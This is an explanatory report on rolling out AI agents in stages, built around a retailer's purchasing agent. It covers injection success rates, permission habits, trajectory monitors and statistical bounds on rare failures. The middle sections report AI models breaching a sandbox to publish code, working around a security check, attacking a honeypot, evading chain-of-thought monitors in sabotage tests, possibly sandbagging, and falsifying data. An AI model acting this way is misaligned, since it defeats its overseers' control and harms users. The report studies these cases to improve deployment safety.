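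Anthropic acknowledged that its agent, which fell for one attack in nine, was not ready for general use. It said it needed the pilot because its own tests couldn't reproduce the variety of real browsing. Others doubted that any amount of piloting would be enough. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic for writing mostly about the risks, but repeated his view from two days earlier that the whole idea of a browser extension like this was probably "fatally flawed".

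In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then the company was using a harder test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and got a hundred attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its new model, Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 11.2%, because the tests differ. On the newer test, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against an older model, Sonnet 4, with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. The rate for Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards was 7.6%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards around the model.

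Anthropic extended access to its other paid plans that December, less than four months after the pilot began. The published success rates come from Anthropic's own attacks, not from the experience of pilot users. They show that the extension had become harder to trick, but are little help in estimating how often anyone tried.

Permissions have loosened along with access. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an automatic check added since the pilot. Before the agent submits a form or sends a message, the check compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, this check is now the default way to approve actions in the newer version of the side panel, where people give the agent its tasks. Adult and piracy sites remain blocked, but the agent may now open a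 financial site if the user agrees. Companies on the Enterprise plan have to switch the extension on themselves.

Anthropic now reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in internal tests that combine techniques known to work. Willison's worry still applies, because at a rate of 0.08% an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once, and somebody may invent a technique that the tests don't include.

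The rules have also become confusing. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions the agent may never take, whatever the user's settings, but the announcement of the new side panel says the agent asks before making a purchase. A company that plans to rely on such a rule should test it.

### How permissions loosen in use

Anthropic deliberately loosened the extension's permissions, but users also gradually loosen permissions themselves. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which until August 2026 asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

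Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible for programming, where a person can stop the agent halfway and restore the old files. Watching for trouble would work badly for the purchasing agent, because the supplier may have read a bad email before the buyer notices it.

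Users who still approve each step often don't look closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read the plans but approve permission requests without reading them closely.

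Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them what the study measured. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts. An automatic check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

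These numbers come from a company that was about to make auto mode its default, and testers working on somebody else's project have less at stake than programmers working on their own. Even so, a refusal rate of one in seven is very low, and the decline over a session is consistent with people getting used to clicking. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

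By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had also created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Some of these rules permitted nearly anything, for instance by allowing every Python program. A manager who looked only at the official setting would believe that people were still approving each action, when they had stopped doing so months earlier.

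The same habit could make the chain's record unreliable. The buyer in the first wave sees 200 drafts a day, or one every two and a half minutes, and nearly all of them are fine. She caught three wrong orders in 3,000 drafts. If she was no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, those drafts probably contained about 22 wrong orders in total.

### Permissions for the purchasing agent

The chain writes down what the agent may do now and what it might be allowed to do later if the record meets the gate's criteria.

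| Action | First wave | Possible later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier mail | Twenty known suppliers | The open inbox |
| Look up orders and past prices | Alone | Alone, but never in a session that reads strangers' mail and can send or order without approval |
| Answer questions about deliveries | Draft only; a buyer sends | Send alone from a fixed template; ask about anything else |
| Match invoices to orders | Propose a match; a buyer confirms | Alone if every figure agrees; otherwise ask |
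| Place repeat orders | Draft only; a buyer orders | Alone up to €500; ask above that |
| Cancel or change an order | Never | Propose; a buyer decides |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | Never |
| Delete mail or records | Never | Never |
| Use a supplier's web portal | Never | Read alone, if the supplier agrees; ask before changing anything |
| Start subagents or more copies | Never | Never; only the IT department can |
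| Daily limits | 250 emails, eight hours, no spending | €2,000 per copy and €20,000 for the whole fleet |

An employee makes any changes to suppliers' bank details at every stage, even if the agent turns out to be very good at making them. A single mistake could send a large payment to a fraudster, and the changes are rare enough for the employee to phone the supplier each time on a number the chain already has.

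Each permission in the table is set in the mail program, the order system or the network, so none relies on the agent's instructions alone. The agent also stops and calls a buyer if it drafts a second order for the same item on the same day.

To keep the buyer attentive, the chain shows her each order next to the supplier's email and the previous order for the same item, with any difference in quantity or price in bold. Simple delivery answers go into a separate list that she reads twice a day. Every week, the second employee, who reads the log in the evening, adds a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and records how many the buyer catches. If she approves one, the order system rejects it.

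Neither buyer can change the agent's permissions or create an exception. A buyer who needs an exception asks the purchasing manager and the IT department, and the exception expires after a week.

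## Monitoring the first wave and learning from its failures

The retail chain will decide whether to expand the rollout based on its agent's record over the next three weeks. That record is useful only if someone can reconstruct what happened from the log, and if the chain has defined before launch what counts as a failure.

### What to record

The log should contain everything the agent read, including attachments and tool outputs, and every action it took or attempted. Each entry should also record the time and the model version, instructions and permissions in force, since a change to any of the last three makes it doubtful that the agent is still the same one. When a person approves a draft, the log should show who approved it, how long they had it open and what they changed. If a buyer approves a draft order after two seconds, her approval is weaker evidence that the order is correct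 than if she had compared it with the previous one.

The log should also include near misses, which are failures that something other than the agent stopped, such as the buyer, a restricted login or luck. The three wrong orders that the buyer caught in 3,000 drafts are near misses, and we can learn more about the agent from them than from the absence of wrong deliveries.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends counting violations both by step and by episode, or whole job. Counts by step show which tools and actions cause trouble, while counts by episode show how often a job contains any violation. If a job takes twelve steps and one step in a thousand contains a violation, about 1.2% of jobs contain at least one, roughly twelve times the rate per step. The survey also suggests recording how many steps pass before the first violation, which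 separates an agent that fails immediately from one that fails after hours of good work.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as a failure

By the end of the third week, the purchasing manager will probably want to expand the rollout. That can lead the manager to blame a wrong quantity on the supplier's misunderstanding, or to dismiss an attempt to open a forbidden file as harmless because the system refused it. Written definitions of failure make this harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar precaution. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, and later compared them with real use.

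Definitions also need severity levels, so that a clumsy sentence doesn't count the same as a leaked price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions. The chain can use fewer levels.

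| Event in the first wave | How the chain counts it | Who reviews it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something it may never do, even if the system rejects it | Serious failure | IT department, at once; the agent stops |
| After a refusal, the agent seeks the same result another way | Serious failure | IT department, at once; the agent stops |
| A draft reveals one supplier's price to another | Serious failure, even if the buyer deletes it | Second employee, as soon as anyone notices; the agent stops |
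| A draft order has a wrong item, quantity or address | Failure, whether or not the buyer notices | Second employee, the same evening |
| The buyer approves a deliberately wrong test draft | Failure of the review, recorded separately | Purchasing manager, the next morning |
| A reply is clumsy but correct | No failure | Nobody |

For anything the table doesn't cover, the second employee sets the level by judging what would have happened if nothing had stopped the agent. The purchasing manager can add a comment but can't change the level. Failures that nobody notices will still be missing from the record, which weakens any statistics based on it.

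### Harm that only a sequence reveals

A budget can stop an agent that keeps repeating a permitted action, such as restarting a program, but it doesn't help if a few permitted actions are harmful only in combination. For example, the purchasing agent is allowed to look up a competitor's price to judge an offer and to draft a reply to a supplier. If it copies the price into the reply, sending the reply would leak the price, even though both actions were permitted.

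*TRACE* (2026) proposes a way to condense long logs for a safety check and describes three patterns of evidence: compositional, delayed and sparse. The leaked price is compositional evidence because neither step looks wrong on its own. Evidence is delayed when, for example, an agent saves a wrong warehouse address on Monday and uses it in an order on Thursday. It is sparse when a log of six hundred ordinary lines includes a single line about an unfamiliar bank account.

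The finished job is no better guide, as the tests with planted attacks showed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives an example in which weeks of computation are lost with a directory that held the only copy of an experiment. It also cites research in which agents under pressure reported successes they had not achieved. An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence that a job went well.

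Longer work gives an agent more chances to overstep, and the risk may grow faster than the number of tasks. OpenAI tested this with its always-on agents, called dots. Each test had a first task, five or ten related ones and a final one, all in the same environment. What the user had authorised often changed between tasks, and the agent had to work it out from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of the shorter tests and 19.7% of the longer ones. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14%. None of the violations was severe, but the result suggests that an agent with a good record in half-hour sessions may not do as well in week-long ones.

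### How trajectory monitoring works

Trajectory monitoring means reviewing an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each action alone. A person can do it, as the chain's second employee does every evening, but software has to do most of it once the logs get long. The monitor OpenAI runs on Astra reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning. It checks for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes that nobody requested.

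The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it before each action. If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation, review the actions and decide whether it is safe to continue. The monitor stays on if the work resumes. When a company runs Astra from its own software through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead. Some requests through that interface carry no lasting identifier, and the monitor can't join them into one trajectory or pause the work automatically. The chain would probably connect its agent through this interface, so its IT department should find out whether the software's requests carry a lasting identifier.

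OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes monitors on every use of Astra as an agent within OpenAI, including during training. These monitors alert staff and trigger a security response to review and interrupt risky activity. The most urgent alerts page the security team.

The agent keeps working while the monitor reads, so it can do harm before the monitor intervenes. This hardly matters for drafts, but nobody can reliably recall a sent email. If the chain later lets the agent send email on its own, the chain should hold each message in the outbox until the monitor has checked it.

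False alarms have a cost as well, because someone has to review them while legitimate work waits. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the chain's emails, and the agent does something serious once in 2,000. In ten working days, the second employee would see about twenty false alarms and at most one real one. She can handle two alarms a day, but she may start to expect that each is false. (At 200,000 emails a day there would be 2,000 false alarms, and finding enough people to review them becomes a problem of its own.)

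*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares an agent's actions with the task the user delegated, and advises people to use its labels only as an aid to their own decisions. A flag doesn't prove that the agent was malicious, and people may rely too much on automated alarms. The chain could follow this advice by having the employee write down why she let a flagged task continue. If she keeps giving the same reason, the monitor needs adjusting.

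A monitor may also miss an agent that is trying to avoid it. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to do a programming job while secretly doing a second task, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only its chain of thought, but a specialised monitor with access to the whole trajectory caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well because Astra sometimes avoided triggering a top-priority alert, which pages the security team. Staff may review lower-priority alerts too late to prevent harm.

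OpenAI told the model to hide in these tests, so the results don't measure how often it would do so unprompted. But they are a reason not to rely on the chain of thought alone. Astra often writes short chains of thought that leave out what a monitor needs, and it can follow instructions about what to write in them. Among chains of thought of similar length, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

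### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI ran a small deployment that followed most of the steps a staged rollout should include. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI limited it to monitored use inside the company.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules ask participants to submit code publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it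 from outside systems, then published the submission.

The effect resembled a prompt injection, though no attacker had planted those rules. The model followed text it found while working instead of the user's instruction. A supplier's order form with the line "confirm by return email" could lead the purchasing agent to make the same mistake.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same contest. Opus found the submission and built on it. The leaked material was a better way to train a small model, so the copying did no obvious harm, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the material had been customer data.

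In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its assigned problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to retrieve them, and when a security check blocked the attempt, it worked around the check. It said so openly, both to the user and in its chain of thought. Anyone who read the session from the beginning would have understood what it was doing, but the individual steps looked acceptable when checked one at a time.

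OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. A good test, in its view, resembles real work both in content and in length.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
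- It added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to take a closer look.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported in July that there had been no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The safeguards were deliberately cautious at first, and the company has been tuning them to interrupt less.

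The only published account is OpenAI's, and it omits how many people used the model, how many sessions went wrong and how long the pause lasted. The replayed sessions were few, and they contained the failures the safeguards were meant to catch, so the safeguards should be expected to catch at least those. A replay also doesn't reproduce a session exactly, because the model's choices vary between runs and OpenAI could rebuild the original environment only imperfectly. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have acted differently.

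One of the missed actions shows why severity needs to be defined in advance. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI lists this as a low-severity incident. Under the chain's rule, severity depends on what would have happened if nothing had stopped the agent, which in this case would depend on what else was running on the machine.

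Even so, OpenAI found the failures while few people had access, and it stopped before expanding access. The chain can follow the same procedure if its log is complete enough to rebuild a session, including the emails and order records as they were at the time. The chain should also withhold a few incidents from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions, so that it can test the agent on cases nobody has tuned it to pass.

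### Tests modelled on an incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether other models would do something similar. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which a model must attack an assigned piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and put a second copy of the text in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into this decoy, or honeypot, was difficult but easier than solving the assigned problem.

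Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy in 55.4% of runs, according to the system card (OpenAI first reported 56%). In a slightly revised version of the test, it did so in 59.6% of runs. Astra didn't go after the decoy in either version. It solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed without cheating, which is what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on such decoys, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If it had trained Astra on the incident itself, a perfect score might show only that Astra had learned to avoid that one mistake. OpenAI also cautions that two planted systems in unusually hard cybersecurity problems provide limited evidence about anything else, and its other tests support that caution.

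| Behaviour in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the improvement is largest in situations like the Hugging Face attack and much smaller in realistic ones. It suggests that OpenAI may have fixed individual symptoms without addressing the cause. That may be right, but a less worrying explanation is that the limits are less clear in realistic situations. Breaking into a separate system is clearly forbidden, while an access error during office work may only mean that the agent used the wrong link.

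AISI also built a test from real attempts by models to get malicious code into public software projects. Other AI models simulated the entire environment, so the agent couldn't reach real people. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet use was permitted, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. The zero result in OpenAI's decoy test therefore didn't hold in this situation.

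### Simulated deployment

A developer can also estimate how a new model will behave by testing it on real past conversations. OpenAI removes the last response from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. For agents, another AI model simulates the tools so that the new model can't change any live system. The monitor then labels what the new model did.

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its agent for programmers. A monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%), with none at level 4 for either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise reports more than 54,000 tasks and roughly half as many serious flags for Astra. With so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, assuming the flags are independent. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often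 than Sol for searching for credentials.

Most of the serious cases were attempts to finish the job by exceeding the user's permission. In one, an employee asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code and merge it once certain conditions were met. Astra switched on every action available in the connected systems and turned off the requirement to approve each one. An instruction check that tested only whether the helper worked would have passed Astra's setup.

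OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares such simulations with what happened after release. Across several models, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred ten times in 100,000 messages might be estimated at fifteen or about seven. The worst estimates were off by roughly ten times that factor. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. This is a serious limit for a fleet of agents, which could encounter that behaviour daily if it handled 200,000 emails a day. The paper reports that the method still did substantially better than other approaches for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half.

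The old conversations can also be a poor guide to new ones, because people give a more capable agent different work. OpenAI replaces only the final response, and another model has done everything before it, so a problem that develops over many of Astra's own responses may not show up.

The chain can use the same method when its provider offers a new model. It can replay the 3,000 emails from the first wave in a disconnected copy of the order system and compare the new model's drafts with the ones the buyer approved. This costs little, and mistakes can't reach suppliers. But the archive contains no mail from strangers, so the replay doesn't test how the new model handles it.

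### When a model recognises a test

All these results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI has published an example in which a model completing a survey reasoned about which answer would earn the best grade. A model that behaves well to earn a good grade may behave differently when it detects no grader.

This problem is more likely to affect the decoy test than the simulation. According to the critique on LessWrong, the set-up is contrived and probably easy to recognise, and Astra may have recognised it without mentioning it in its chain of thought. OpenAI found much more reasoning about grading in this test than in the simulation, although most of it was about whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible. If Astra did recognise the test, the result still shows that it could identify the decoy as off limits and leave it alone, but it is weak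 evidence that Astra would do the same during a real job.

Simulated work looks more like ordinary work than traditional tests do. In OpenAI's earlier study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. The match was less close for Astra, which showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI therefore removed every task in which either model had shown such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Openly expressed suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but OpenAI can't remove the cases in which a model recognised the test and wrote nothing about it.

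A second critique, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, rejects using flags on everyday tasks to support broad claims about a model's alignment. The objection is strongest for rare, high-stakes situations. Most of the 54,218 tasks probably gave the model little to gain by breaking a rule, so a low flag rate mainly shows how it handles routine programming. That is still useful to a company that wants an agent for routine work.

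Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, had three days to test Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra indicated in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

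A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities. The AI news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is very worried that Astra is already doing this on some safety tasks. His worry deserves attention because of his job, but it isn't evidence that Astra has done this.

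A model that recognises a test may behave worse, because it believes that nothing around it is real. Astra often considered this possibility in AISI's simulations, and AISI doesn't yet know how far it influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, the 12% would overstate the danger in real settings. But models have previously attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that the systems were simulated.

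The first wave avoids part of the problem because its emails and suppliers are real. The agent may still behave differently if it can tell someone is watching closely. The chain should leave words such as "pilot" and "trial" out of the agent's instructions and keep the second employee's notes where the agent can't read them.

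## How much a clean first wave proves

After three weeks, the retail chain has a log of 3,000 emails. The buyer caught three wrong orders, but suppose nobody found a serious failure, such as one supplier's price in a reply to another. The purchasing manager wants to know how many serious failures a thousand copies would cause. An agent that leaks a price once in 5,000 emails on average would have had a better than even chance of finishing the three weeks without a leak, so the log doesn't show that the rate of serious failures is zero.

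### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the agent's true rate of serious failures and n the number of tasks it has done. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no serious failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 3,000, that chance is less than one in a trillion, so the manager can rule out a failure rate that high. The manager can't rule out a rate of one in 5,000, because the chance of no serious failures would then be 55%.

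Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They reject every rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, which leaves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 as the limiting case. Solving for p gives the highest rate that is still credible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen tasks, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tasks, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. Suppose the chain now starts a thousand copies that do 100 tasks a day each, half the pace of the first one. Together they would do 100,000 tasks a day and could cause 100 serious failures daily, though the record is also consistent with none. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the chain would need 300,000 clean tasks, which would take the single copy of the first wave about six years.

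The three wrong orders give an observed rate of 0.1%, but by the same 95% standard the true rate could be as high as about 7.75/n, or 0.26%. At 100,000 tasks a day, that would be 260 wrong orders.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means an agent worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This is different from a 95% probability that the agent is better than the bound. That probability also depends on what the chain had reason to believe beforehand, and Bayesian inference calculates it by updating that earlier belief with the record.

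### Failures that nobody noticed

The bound assumes that monitoring records every failure. If monitoring catches only a share s of them, recorded failures occur at the rate p × s. A clean record limits p × s to 3/n, so it limits the true rate p to 3/(ns).

The chain can estimate s from the wrong drafts that the second employee deliberately adds to the queue. If she planted fifteen and the buyer caught twelve, s would be 80%, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 125 failures a day for the thousand copies. If the buyer had caught only 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, the bound would be 735 failures a day. Because fifteen drafts is a small sample, the true share the buyer catches could be as low as 56% by the 95% standard, which would put the bound at about 0.18%.

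All fifteen drafts contained wrong orders, though. A leaked price is harder to spot because the buyer has to recognise that the number belongs to another supplier. The second employee should plant leaked prices too and calculate a separate share for them.

Counting different kinds of failure together can also make a system look safer than it is. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Their example log has 50,000 decisions with two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor couldn't tell how many dangers the monitor had missed. They find that even attempts to interpret such coarse records cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

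### Self-driving cars and very rare harm

For rare and severe harm, the 3/n rule requires more operation than anyone can complete before release. In the United States there is about one death per 100 million miles of driving. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the standard calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average human driver.

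By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human average. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but those are evidence about safety only to the extent that the simulation matches real driving.

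Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of miles required. Bishop and colleagues estimate that engineers with good reason to be 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million fatality-free miles. The engineers would have to justify that 90% confidence with evidence other than those miles.

The purchasing agent has the same problem with payments to fraudsters. To show that these happen at most once in ten million emails, the chain would need to process 30 million emails without one. Its suppliers together send 200,000 a day, so this would take 150 days of full operation, by which time the rollout would be long over. The chain therefore has to rely on the rule that the agent never changes bank details.

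### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues ask how much further a system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon. Estimating it is a more modest goal than proving that the failure rate is tiny.

Their calculation starts with a prior belief, which is what people had reason to think about the system before it began operating. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify a belief that detailed. Bishop and colleagues ask only for the probability that the system has no relevant fault and will never cause this kind of mishap. They then consider every way of spreading the remaining probability over the possible failure rates and use the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. This method is called conservative Bayesian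 inference.

Suppose the chain was 92% sure from the start that its agent would never leak a price. An agent that leaked often would almost certainly have done so within the first wave of 3,000 emails, and one that leaked once in ten million would hardly matter in the near future. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 8% is therefore that the agent leaks about once in 8,000 emails, which is rare enough to pass the first wave by luck but frequent enough to cause a leak soon.

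Such an agent had a 69% chance of a clean first wave, so the clean record reduces the probability that the chain has one only from 8% to 5.6%. Over the next 15,000 emails it would leak at least once with a probability of 85%. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of 4.8%, just under the limit. The 3,000 clean emails therefore support 15,000 more, or five times as many. The general formula is

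T_hor = k × T_past

where T_past is the operation completed without a mishap, T_hor is the confidence horizon, and k depends on the prior belief and the required confidence. In this example k is 5.

It may not be reasonable to be 92% sure that an agent is faultless. Bishop and colleagues consider this kind of confidence plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for the control software of self-driving cars, which is complex and relies on machine learning. They find it more plausible for a simple, separate safety device, such as one that brakes when a fixed obstacle comes too close. The chain's equivalent is the login that can't place orders. That restriction depends on a few settings that the IT department can test, so the chain might well be 92% sure that no order goes out without a buyer. The chain has no comparable reason to believe that the model will never put the wrong price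 in a draft.

For a complex system, planners can instead start by believing that the failure rate is below some very small limit, but the simple formula then works only for a while. Bishop and colleagues give the example of test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month, with an assumed limit of one accident per 100 million kilometres. Over the first 100 car-months, even an accident rate at that limit would add only about 1% to the risk, so the approximation is acceptable. If the chain assumed a limit of one failure in a million tasks, a thousand copies would reach the same 1% in 48 minutes of an eight-hour day.

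### The same horizon in days

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If each agent does 100 tasks a day, one agent takes 1,000 days to reach a horizon of 100,000 tasks, and 1,000 copies take one day. The table shows the horizon that 3,000 clean tasks would support at 95% confidence, with times based on an eight-hour working day.

| Prior belief that the agent has no such fault | Horizon | One copy | A thousand copies |
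|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 tasks | 6 days | 3 minutes |
| 82% | 3,000 tasks | 30 days | 14 minutes |
| 92% | 15,000 tasks | 150 days | 72 minutes |
| Just under 95% | 300,000 tasks | 3,000 days | 3 days |

Between the last two rows, the prior belief rises by less than three percentage points, but the horizon grows twentyfold. The chain can't tell from three weeks of email which of the two beliefs was right. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and that confidence about a future much longer than the record has to come mostly from what people knew beforehand.

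In one example, five vehicles designed for closed settings, such as self-moving cranes in a factory, operate for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With a prior belief of 92%, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years of operation for the five vehicles. When a production line then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. If the line adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

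If a fleet grows at a constant rate from the beginning, its total operation increases with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is t_hor = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t_past. With k = 5, one year without a mishap supports almost another year and a half, and the horizon keeps moving forward as long as nothing goes wrong.

Agents can be copied much faster than a production line can build vehicles. If the five vehicles became a thousand overnight, they would use up their 600 vehicle-months in 18 days. The horizon also has to be long enough for managers to notice a problem and decide what to do. If the chain reviews its agents once a week, a thousand copies working five days need a horizon of at least 500,000 tasks. With a prior belief of 92%, that horizon requires 100,000 clean tasks, and the chain has 3,000.

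### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in his *SCSC Talk* (2022) that this kind of expansion, which uses mishap-free testing to justify more testing, exposes the public to undue risk. He makes the same criticism of phased releases of software updates and of arguments that a system is "probably perfect", the kind of belief Bishop and colleagues start from.

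The prior belief is an obvious weak point. Suppose planners are 92% sure that their system has no fault, but only half of the systems that inspire such confidence are faultless. After 3,000 clean tasks, the chance of a failure in the next 15,000 could be as high as 35%, even though the planners believe it is below 5%. The first wave would probably not have revealed their error, because the worst kind of faulty system in this calculation had a 64% chance of passing it. A later failure would reveal the error, but it might also injure a pedestrian who never agreed to be part of the test.

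Rare events add to the problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 billion simulated miles based on those data. Even if the road tests go perfectly, the developer will have missed many of the kinds of events that each occur once in 100 million miles. There may be a great many such kinds, so a large fleet can meet one or another of them far more often than once in 100 million miles. With a thousand kinds, a car would meet one every 100,000 miles on average.

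Koopman's alternative is to expand on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the earlier paper with Wagner, the decision to deploy depends on four things:

- as much testing, simulation and analysis as is practicable;
- evidence that the engineers followed sound practices, such as keeping the data for safety validation out of the training data;
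- feedback from operation, including a response to every near miss before anyone gets hurt;
- a safety culture in which nobody lowers the initial standard because a later update can fix the faults.

This approach still allows small pilots. Before one starts, the developer must have good reason to expect that the vehicle is safe enough for that scale.

Bishop and colleagues set conditions that answer part of Koopman's objection. They recommend the method for simple vehicles in controlled environments, but for cars on public roads only in the early phase. The prior belief has to come from good engineering and verification. A single mishap removes all the confidence, and ideally they would count potential accidents as mishaps too. Past and future tasks must also come from the same mix of conditions, so a record from summer doesn't justify operation in winter.

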